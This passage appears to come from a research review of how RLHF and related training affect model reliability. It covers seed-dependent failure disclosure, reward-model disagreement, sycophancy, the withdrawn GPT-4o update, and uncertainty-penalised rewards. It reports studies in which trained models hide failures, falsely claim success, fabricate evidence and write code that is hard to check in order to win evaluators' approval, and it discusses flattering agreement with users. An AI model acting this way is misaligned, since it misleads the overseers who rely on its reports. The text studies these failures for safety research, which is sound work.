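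Only two studies, by Leng and colleagues and by Tian and colleagues, compared models before and after preference training on both calibration and some measure of sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found that the answer probabilities of Llama-2-70B generally became worse on both after RLHF. To measure sensitivity, they rank answers by confidence, keep only the most confident share, and average the accuracy over all possible shares. Unlike AUROC, this measure depends heavily on the model's overall accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time scores about 0.90 even if its confidence is random, while a model that is right half the time scores only about 0.85 even if its confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly. A lower score after RLHF could therefore reflect less accurate answers rather than less informative confidence.

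Recalibration may sometimes lower a model's score on the same measure. On trivia, Llama-2-70B-Chat's stated confidence had less than half the calibration error of its sampled answers, but its score fell from 0.87 to about 0.8. ChatGPT's score rose slightly, from 0.87 to between 0.88 and 0.90.

The evidence for overconfidence after post-training is therefore much stronger than the evidence for lost information. The clearest loss occurred in the control run, where a biased reward acted directly on stated confidence and reduced AUROC to chance on several question sets. Ordinary PPO, whose prompts did not ask for confidence, had no consistent effect on AUROC in the same model. Even in the control run, the information may have survived elsewhere in the model, since Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B's activations predicted its judgements of its own answers better than its stated confidence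 did.

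## What repeated training runs reveal

The GPT-4 calibration plots and the Mistral-7B comparison each follow one model through one training run, so they can't show whether the same recipe would give the same result again. Training depends on arbitrary choices, such as the order of the prompts and the random sampling of the policy's answers. A number called the seed sets these choices, so a developer can repeat a run with a new seed and keep everything else the same.

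*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats repeated runs of the same recipe as the control condition for comparing recipes, because they show how much results vary when the recipe stays the same. In its experiments, the variation between runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually report. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two rewards with three runs each. The measured effect on behaviour was +0.05, −0.07 and +0.11 for the first reward, and +0.08, +0.11 and +0.06 for the second. Comparing only the second run of each would have put the second reward's effect 0.18 above the first's, while comparing only the third would have put it 0.05 below.

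*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Those models may behave differently outside that domain, in which case arbitrary choices determine which behaviour the developer gets. Underspecification implies that the models vary, but not that they all get worse. Detecting this variation requires repeating the training, because comparing one model with its starting point can only show whether that model declined.

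Some behaviour varies very little between training runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports three runs that trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write code. The trained models solved 61.7% of problems on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the rate of failures from exceeding resource limits averaged 17.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), a score for political agreement had a typical standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.076 across three seeds, depending on the model and training method.

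### Reward models that disagree

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether reward models trained on human preferences are underspecified. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five copies of a T5 language model that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 reward models of the largest size agreed with the raters on 71.4% of held-out pairs on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, they ranked different ones first more than half the time.

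During RLHF, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers agreed less and less, especially when the KL penalty was weak. This is direct evidence for the critique's first claim, because the comparisons came from people and the disagreement grew during training. The disagreement doesn't show which reward model was right, or reveal errors that all 25 shared.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) measured disagreement among ten reward models trained on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons. On each of four test sets, the variance of the ten scores for an answer averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of about two points. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers also varied considerably across models, so different zero points cannot fully explain the disagreement.

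The ten models shared most of their parameters, although the paper describes them as independently trained. Banerjee and colleagues trained one complete reward model, froze everything except its output layer, added nine more output layers, and trained all ten on the same data at once. The layers could therefore differ only in their starting values and in the extra training one of them had received. An output layer on a frozen model normally has one best fit, so the models may have disagreed more because training was unfinished than because there were several equally good ways to fit the preferences. The 25 separately fine-tuned models are better evidence of underspecification.

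Banerjee and colleagues propose multiplying the KL penalty on each answer by the variance of its reward, which discourages the policy from moving towards answers with uncertain scores. For each of seven combinations of policy and reward model, they trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the new penalty. With GPT-2 as the policy and the ten output layers as the reward, 29% of the ordinary policies scored worse than the starting model on a larger reward model, compared with 5% of the variance-weighted ones. Average reward was about the same (0.31 and 0.34). However, the ordinary penalty had a weight of 1, while the variances on the test sets averaged more than 4, so the new penalty was probably stronger overall. A stronger penalty that ignored variance might also have made the policies more alike, but the main experiments did not test one.

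### Twenty runs of the same training

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied failure disclosure, a model's admission that its attempted solution failed. In their main task, Countdown, the model must combine four numbers with arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target. A program can check every answer, so the researchers knew which attempts had failed.

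Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, was fine-tuned on 865 correct solutions and 135 attempts that ended with an admission of failure. It was then trained with GRPO for 300 steps. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, not on whether the model admitted a failure. This was not RLHF, because it used no human preferences, no learned reward and no KL penalty. One failed answer ended "No exact solution turned up in this search." Another presented a wrong expression as correct and included a false verification.

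The researchers repeated the reinforcement learning with 20 seeds and tested each model on 480 answers to the same 20 problems. The solve rate ranged from 0.340 to 0.490, with a standard deviation of 0.047. The share of failures that the model disclosed varied more, from 0.257 to 0.903, with a standard deviation of 0.185. With a few hundred failures per model, sampling error would account for a standard deviation of only about 0.03 in that share. The two rates were essentially uncorrelated across runs, so choosing the model that solved the most problems would not have helped a developer find one that disclosed its failures.

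Average disclosure fell slightly, from 0.677 before reinforcement learning to 0.628 after. Ten runs produced models that disclosed more than the starting model, and ten produced models that disclosed less. A researcher with a single run would have been as likely to report that this training improves disclosure as that it damages it. With this much variation, it takes about 13 runs to estimate average disclosure to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, whereas one run is enough for the solve rate.

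The spread between runs grew during training, from a standard deviation of 0.061 at step 15 to 0.139 at step 150 and 0.185 at step 300. A run's rank at step 150 barely predicted its rank at the end. Longer training may produce a real decline. Feng and colleagues continued three runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to step 600, and by their main measure disclosure fell to 0.039 in one and to zero in the other two. Disclosure in five runs of a 7-billion-parameter model still ranged from 0 to 0.918 at step 600.

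Two features of the test could have exaggerated the spread. The main measure searches for particular phrases, so it can miss admissions worded differently. The broadest alternative measure reduced the standard deviation of disclosure from 0.185 to 0.113, still more than twice that of the solve rate. The researchers also chose the 20 problems because the starting model had failed on them and admitted it. On 80 other problems, disclosure still ranged from 0.12 to 0.88.

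They repeated the experiment with other models, a shortest-path task and PPO.

| Setting | Runs | Failure disclosure | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 0.257–0.903 | 0.340–0.490 |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 0.072–0.903 | 0.375–0.492 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0.000–0.986 | 0.460–0.610 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 0.000–0.770 | 0.150–0.561 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown | 8 | 0.056–0.628 | 0.302–0.619 |
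| Qwen2.5-1.5B with PPO, Countdown | 8 | 0.673–0.814 | 0.227–0.263 |

The contrast between the two rates is weaker in the 7B and 32B models, because their solve rates also varied widely. The 32B experiment rules out the explanation that the instability depends on fine-tuning a model to admit failure, because its prompt simply asked for admissions. The phrase-based measure missed many admissions, and a corrected estimate puts disclosure between 0.173 and 1.000.

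The narrower range with PPO matters because RLHF often uses this algorithm. Feng and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether PPO caused the narrower range, because the models trained with it also solved fewer problems. Some other models, including Phi-4 and a distilled Qwen model, also showed no comparable spread in small tests with three runs each. This kind of training can therefore produce large variation in disclosure, but it does not always do so.

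### How rounding errors change a model

Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. To test whether differences this small matter, Feng and colleagues kept the seed fixed and processed each batch of 32 answers in groups of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. In exact arithmetic, all six versions would make the same update to the model.

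Disclosure ranged from 0.186 with groups of 1 to 0.848 with groups of 16, while the solve rate stayed between 0.327 and 0.463. When the researchers ran one version five times without changes, the results matched bit for bit. Switching to another type of GPU lowered disclosure from 0.787 to 0.204 at a similar solve rate.

Such differences can grow because the policy trains on its own answers. A tiny change in the model eventually alters a sampled word, the altered answer leads to a different update, and later answers diverge further. Training tends to correct changes that make the model solve fewer problems, because they reduce its reward, but there is no similar pressure to correct changes in disclosure.

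The divergence can also start late. The researchers restored a complete saved state from step 150, including the optimiser's memory and the order of future prompts, and changed only the random draws for later answers. Ten continuations ended with disclosure between 0.112 and 0.880, the widest range in eight such tests, four of which measured disclosure and four a neutral phrase. The median standard deviation was 0.10. In the narrowest disclosure test, from step 240, the continuations ranged from 0.605 to 0.871. Testing a model partway through training is therefore a poor substitute for testing the final one.

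### Behaviour that the reward leaves open

GRPO discourages admissions, but this does not seem to explain the instability. In each group of answers to a problem, GRPO makes the words of below-average answers less likely. Admissions appear in failed answers, so GRPO discourages them whenever a group contains both successes and failures. Removing this effect did not reduce the spread between runs, and it lowered the solve rate by about six points.

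The same instability can affect words that have nothing to do with failure. Feng and colleagues added "Thanks for the question." to half of the fine-tuning examples, regardless of whether the attempt had succeeded. Before reinforcement learning, the model used the phrase in 49% of its answers. Afterward, the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across 20 runs.

They then made the phrase depend on the prompt. Each prompt ended with "Marker: A" or "Marker: B", and the fine-tuning examples included the phrase only after A. The later reward still did not depend on the phrase. At step 300, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly, and the other followed it with at least 99% accuracy. This suggests that any weakly constrained behaviour can drift, and that learning a clear rule beforehand can prevent the drift even if the reward never depends on following it.

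The strength of the constraint probably isn't the whole explanation. In other experiments, the researchers replaced the admission of failure in the fine-tuning examples with an irrelevant sentence. Two such sentences had the same role in training, but a line about roses and violets ended up with rates between 0.10 and 0.91, while a line about a copper kettle stayed between 0.59 and 0.94.

Telling the model it had failed did not stabilise disclosure either. The researchers stopped failed Countdown answers at the point where an admission could begin and inserted the paragraph break that preceded admissions in the fine-tuning examples. In the main set of runs, the break alone reduced the standard deviation of disclosure from 0.156 to 0.069. Adding a message that the checking program had rejected the answer did not reduce it further. Supplying the opening words of an admission raised the disclosure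 rate by another 14 to 17 points. The experiment can't show whether models that stayed silent had recognised their errors.

### Keeping failed answers close to the starting model

Feng and colleagues reduced the spread with a penalty they call failure-conditional reference anchoring. It applies to every token of an answer that is wrong but correctly formatted. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, the penalty for each token is

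β · (e^d − d − 1), where d = log π_ref − log π.

Here π and π_ref are the token's probabilities under the current policy and the starting model. The expression in brackets is zero if the probability hasn't changed, about 0.31 if it has halved, and about 0.19 if it has doubled. The researchers set β to 0.04.

In 20 pairs of 1.5B Countdown runs, anchoring reduced the standard deviation of disclosure from 0.189 to 0.089. (The unanchored figure differs slightly from the earlier 0.185 because the researchers sampled new answers from the same models.) It also lowered the solve rate by six percentage points. On the shortest-path task, the standard deviation fell by about 70% and the solve rate by eight percentage points.

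Part of the benefit of anchoring came from slower learning. The anchored runs solved about as many problems at step 300 as the unanchored runs had at step 150, when the unanchored runs' standard deviation of disclosure was 0.139. The anchored runs' standard deviation was still 36% lower than that. Applying the penalty only to the last part of failed answers, where admissions appear, had no detectable effect on the spread. Nearly all the benefit remained when the penalty applied only to the reasoning before that point, and the solve rate fell by about as much as with the full penalty.

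The 7B results were better. Across 19 pairs, the standard deviation fell from 0.281 to 0.090, average disclosure rose from 0.32 to 0.80, and the solve rate rose by about seven points. False claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures. These results cover one model on one task, and Feng and colleagues don't conclude that anchoring has no downside in larger models. They also cite preliminary work by other researchers in which KL penalties made models' written reasoning less faithful in some coding tasks.

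Anchoring doesn't use second-order feedback. It requires knowing that an answer is wrong, but not whether the model reported the failure accurately. This counts against the idea that only a signal about reliability can stop reliability drift. However, anchoring preserves the starting model's behavior, and the 1.5B model left about a third of its failures undisclosed before reinforcement learning began. Rewarding admissions directly could raise the disclosure rate, but only while the policy still produces some admissions.

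The findings may apply less strongly to RLHF, which normally includes a KL penalty. When Feng and colleagues applied their penalty to every answer, including correct ones, the standard deviation of disclosure fell to 0.069, so the usual RLHF penalty may already suppress some of this variation. Preference training also differs in what it rewards. Admitting failure doesn't affect the score from a program that checks only the final expression, but a human rater may prefer an answer for admitting failure or choose a more confident one.

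## Evidence from human raters and deployed products

If raters preferred answers whose confidence matched the facts, ordinary comparisons would already provide the information that is missing according to the critique. Studies of raters' choices suggest that comparisons do provide some of it, but that raters are also biased against expressed doubt and tend to reward agreement.

### How people treat expressed doubt

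*Relying on the Unreliable* examines four sets of comparisons used to train an open reward model, including Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. The researchers counted hedges, such as "I'm not sure", and expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure". They found that raters disliked doubt but didn't favour extra certainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones, while expressions of certainty appeared in 2.95% of rejected answers and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged answers 9% less often than plain statements and 8% less often than answers with added certainty.

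The raters' bias against hedged answers is small. Every comparison has one chosen and one rejected answer, so the counts imply that a hedged answer won about 47% of the time. But the reward model trained on these comparisons scored hedged statements so far below plain ones that, under the Bradley-Terry formula, the plain statement should nearly always win. The researchers tested the model on fragments such as "I think it's", with no answer attached, and such unusual text may have widened the gap. The reward model may also have amplified the raters' weak preference.

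The raters may have had good reason to reject some hedged answers. When the researchers prompted nine models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, confidently worded answers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%. Hedged answers in the preference data may also have been wrong more often, and we can't tell from the counts whether raters disliked the hedging or the wrong answers.

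In another experiment, 25 participants saw 106 questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI agent's answer, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed confidence, and about as often when it was a plain statement that didn't mention confidence. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

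Removing a hedge can therefore do harm even when the answer stays the same. In the multiple-choice test, 68% of the hedged answers were wrong. If users behaved like the participants, then for every 100 such answers they would accept about 7 of the 68 wrong ones with the hedges and about 61 without them. A reward model that penalizes hedges would score the unhedged answers higher.

Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds each, with points and feedback after every choice. In one group, the agent used confident wording only for correct answers and hedges only for wrong ones, and participants chose correctly 97% of the time. In another, the agent gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants averaged 76% in the miscalibrated rounds and only 86% in the calibrated ones, so the early errors did lasting harm. In the third, the agent needlessly hedged on five correct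 answers, but this did no lasting harm, as participants later recovered from 66% to 98%.

The researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude spammers, which probably raised these averages. All participants were in the United States. The researchers chose questions that few people could answer from memory, and people who know more about a subject may rely less on wording.

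### Raters who prefer agreement

Raters can also reward a model for matching the user's opinion. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted

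p(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ_i α_i φ_i),

where φ_i is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if neither does. The coefficient α_i measures how much the feature matters when the others are equal.

This simple model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points.

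A difference of six percentage points can still matter after training. A feature that raises the probability of an answer being preferred from 50% to 56% has a coefficient of about 0.24. If the reward model learned exactly that bonus, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 would favour answers with the feature by about 11 to 1, other things being equal. Training would amplify a preference for truthfulness in the same way, so the coefficients alone do not determine whether training makes a model more sycophantic.

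A later analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), found weaker pressure towards agreement in the same Anthropic data and two other collections. Its grader took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This narrows the earlier finding, since raters who reward agreement with a correct user are not rewarding sycophancy.

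Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where agreement was clearly wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty. For each one, they compared a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception with a short correction and with a fuller one that explained the error. To make the endorsements persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

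The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of a user's misconception above a short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a fuller correction above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Human raters, five for each pair, also tended to prefer the fuller correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters had no internet access and were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the experiment tests whether outsiders can recognise a persuasive falsehood, not whether users enjoy hearing that they are right.

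Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat a user's false attribution of a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, repeating the user's error became more common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

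The researchers made the reward model favour the truth more often by starting each conversation it scored with an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Answers selected with this version were less sycophantic than those selected with the original. The reward model therefore already contained some information about truth that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

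Sycophancy can also make admissions of error unreliable. The researchers asked five assistants factual questions and replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers even after stating high confidence in them. Because these experiments tested finished products, they can't show how much of the behaviour came from RLHF.

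### When human approval stops tracking correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to detect. In one task, the model answered questions from QuALITY about passages averaging 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other task used programming problems from APPS, which come with an average of 34 tests each.

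For the reading task, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO against two reward models. One was trained on human judgements of arguments about the passages, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. For programming, they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter coding model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward to imitate human evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49).

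The main study recruited 35 experienced readers through the freelance site Upwork and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Each task had 250 questions, and the raters judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which model had produced them.

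| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Approval rose in all three settings, though true correctness barely improved.

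In the first setting, the evaluators approved more answers and also became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If about half the model's answers were correct both before and after training, the first two columns imply that approval of wrong answers rose by about 22 points and approval of correct answers fell by about 10. With the general reward model, the same calculation gives increases of about 17 points for wrong answers and 2 for correct ones. The evaluators were not very accurate even before training, since guessing would have given a 50% error rate. At 250 words a minute, three minutes is enough to read roughly a fifth of an average passage.

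Lower effort does not seem to explain the change. Readers used the full three minutes for both models. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting.

Wen and colleagues examined why the outputs were convincing. After training, the reading model fabricated more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The coding model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made errors harder to find by reading the code. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program for that problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but was easier to reject.

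The researchers also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This comparison suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general. It does not show how closely the flawed reward resembled one that a developer would use.

### Flaws in the training setup

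Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) mainly challenge that resemblance in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an earlier version of which they posted on LessWrong in December 2025. They inspected the code and found that neither reward model in the reading task received the passage during policy training. The task-specific one had not seen the passages during its own training either. The reward models could therefore favour a persuasive argument but could not check it against the text.

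The policy also lacked information, because the code cut each passage off so early that, according to GPT-4o, about 86–88% of the shortened versions did not contain enough to determine the right answer. In most cases, the policy could only guess and then write a convincing argument for its guess. In the critics' reproduction of the original setup, trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

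Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had gone from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. With enough information, the policy improved its reward by answering correctly.

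A further run casts doubt on the critics' claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. They kept the new model and prompts but again removed most of the passage. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Missing text therefore accounts for most of the difference in learning, but was not enough to produce that pattern in the new setup. The critics did not test whether giving the original model the full text would have removed the problem, because its context window was too short.

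The original researchers told the critics that they had left out the information intentionally, to imitate people who can't check a long text in the time available. The critics reply that the paper never mentioned this choice, and that judges in the earlier work it followed had other ways to assess an argument. A developer might well have a reward model that can't verify an answer, but probably wouldn't withhold most of the text from the policy on purpose.

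The objections to the programming experiment are weaker. The experiment's code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense, unreadable programs. The critics did not retrain the coding model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect. However, the coding model's reward came from two tests rather than a model fitted to human preferences, so the experiment only approximates RLHF.

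The measurement of human error still stands. The critics did not repeat the human study, and nothing in the code changes the fact that people made more mistakes about these models after training. Readers could consult passages that the reward models never saw, but the trained arguments still misled them. This result experimentally supports the proof that raters with a partial view can end up rewarding a model for appearing good. The study does not establish that ordinary RLHF has this effect or how large it would be. Its conditions also made errors more likely, since evaluators with hours to work, or with help checking quotations, would probably catch more.

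Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the coding model's internal activations. They used a variant of a method that had separated good from bad programs almost perfectly (an AUROC of 99.3%) in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the model trained with the easy tests, the variant did little better than chance. A method that detects deliberately trained faults may therefore miss faults that arise unintentionally during training.

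### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

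OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

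A small change in the weights of two signals can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. With a weight of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, the candid answer's combined score is 0.2 points higher than the flattering one's. Changing the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 makes it 0.2 points lower. If the reference model finds the two answers equally likely and β is 0.1, this change reduces the optimal policy's share of candid answers from 88% to 12%. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

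The update generally did well in automated evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour. The small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

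User ratings helped train the model, and user approval was a factor in the decision to release it. A preference for agreeable answers could affect both steps, and Casper and colleagues warned about this overlap between training and testing. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to return to the models that gave them. An A/B test that measures approval and usage could therefore record greater sycophancy as an improvement.

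The testers' unease was a rough form of second-order feedback, because it gave OpenAI a reason to doubt its favourable measurements. OpenAI had this weak warning, but it had no agreed way to weigh the warning against the measurements and no test that could confirm it.

OpenAI responded mainly by changing how it approves releases. It began adding sycophancy tests and committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Qualitative warnings could now stop a release even when A/B results looked good. OpenAI also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback for training, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. These are statements of intent, and the posts include no measurements of sycophancy before or after the update.

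Chandna and colleagues treat user feedback as importantly different from paid annotators' judgements. Users rate answers to their own questions and may enjoy agreement, while annotators usually follow instructions and judge other people's conversations. The episode is therefore better evidence about training on users' approval than about RLHF in general.

### Comparing one release with the next

A developer could look for reliability drift by giving successive models the same tests. Calibration is difficult to track this way from the public record. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent models. Developers do test for hallucination (false statements presented as fact), but in May 2025 OpenAI said it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track overall progress than to block launches.

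A hallucination rate may also fall because a model refuses more questions, not because it is better at identifying which ones it would get wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. If its successor has the same knowledge but refuses 30 of them at random, it will give about 21 wrong answers. The hallucination rate per question falls from 30% to about 21%, but about 30% of the answers it gives are still wrong. A useful comparison would report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, on the same questions and with the same access to tools such as web search.

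Comparing versions of GPT-4o could not isolate the effect of RLHF, because each major update involved new post-training and often combined many smaller adjustments. To measure the effect of the thumbs-up signal, OpenAI would need to train otherwise identical models with and without it, preferably with several seeds for each, and compare them on tests that do not depend on user approval.

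## Trials that penalise uncertain rewards

If each reward score came with an estimate of its uncertainty, a developer could account for doubts like those of OpenAI's testers during training by giving less credit to answers with unreliable scores.

### Three ways to estimate the uncertainty

One estimate of a reward's uncertainty is the variance of its scores across an ensemble of reward models. Because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, two models could agree on every comparison and still give different scores. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained the models with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls all the models towards a common zero.

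A Bayesian last layer needs only one network. The network turns the prompt and answer into a list of features φ, and the output layer multiplies them by weights w to get the score. The developer keeps a normal distribution over the weights, with covariance matrix Σ, instead of only the best-fitting weights. The score then has variance φᵀΣφ, which is larger for combinations of features that the comparisons covered less well. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that this takes one pass through the network plus about d² multiplications for d features. With 4,096 features, that is about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than the pass itself takes. However, the method can't detect a strange answer if the network gives it familiar features.

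Interval predictors estimate a range of plausible ratings. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to output several quantiles of the rating an answer might receive. For the 95% quantile, the training penalty is 0.95 for each point a guess is too low and 0.05 for each point it is too high, so the average penalty is lowest at the value that 95% of ratings fall below. The researchers then use conformal calibration, in which they check the quantiles on rated answers held out from training and choose how many neighbouring quantile bands an interval must include to cover 90% of those ratings. The coverage guarantee applies to new answers drawn from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

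### Missing data and divided raters

A reward can be uncertain because there are too few comparisons or because raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one answer to another, which corresponds to a true score difference of 0.41. The standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.65 with 10 comparisons. It falls to about 0.065 with 1,000, although the raters are as divided as before.

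More comparisons reduce the uncertainty that comes from limited data, but not the uncertainty that comes from people rating the same answer differently. With unlimited data, the members of an ensemble would ideally converge on the same scores, while a quantile interval would settle at the real spread of ratings. Penalising wide intervals can therefore steer a policy away from answers that people rate differently, even when the reward model predicts the spread of those ratings exactly.

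In practice, an ensemble's variance mixes the two. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports much higher variance at the start of policy training when the researchers had reversed 25% of the labels. Noisy labels contain less information, so the ensemble's members can differ more after training on the same number of comparisons. Ordinary comparisons also don't record how sure a rater was. Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual training loss treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. They suggest recording the strength of each preference and fitting it with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

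### From an uncertain score to a lower reward

Suppose the developer has a distribution p(r) over an answer's possible rewards and needs one number to train on. Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q but pays for moving away from p. The adversary chooses Q to minimise

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p).

Write C for the average of e^(−r/β) under p, and let Q*(r) = p(r)·e^(−r/β)/C. The quantity to minimise can then be rearranged as

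−β · log C + β · KL(Q ‖ Q*).

The choice of Q does not affect the first term, and the second is zero when Q equals Q*. The adversary's best choice therefore leaves an effective reward of

r̃ = −β · log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

The argument mirrors the derivation of the optimal policy, except that Q* favours low rewards. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/β) is e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so

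r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

When β = 1, an answer with mean reward 9 and variance 4 has an effective reward of 9 − 2 = 7, and an answer with mean 8 and variance 0.5 has 8 − 0.25 = 7.75. If the two are equally likely under the reference model, training on the means makes the first answer 2.7 times as likely as the second, while training on the effective rewards makes the second 2.1 times as likely as the first.

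Three common rules for combining an ensemble's scores follow from the same formula. As β grows, the adversary can barely move away from p, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty for moving away almost disappears, and the effective reward approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. The third rule subtracts λ times the variance from the mean, where the developer chooses λ. The formula gives this rule when the scores are normally distributed, with λ = 1/(2β).

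The table applies the formula to the earlier ensemble whose members scored an answer at −1, 0, 2, 4 and 5.

| β | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.60 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −24 |

When β is small, the variance penalty produces a score far below −1, the lowest of the five scores, although no weighted average of them could be that low. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalty as the default because a small ensemble provides little information about the rest of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate from five members, with a typical error of about 71%.

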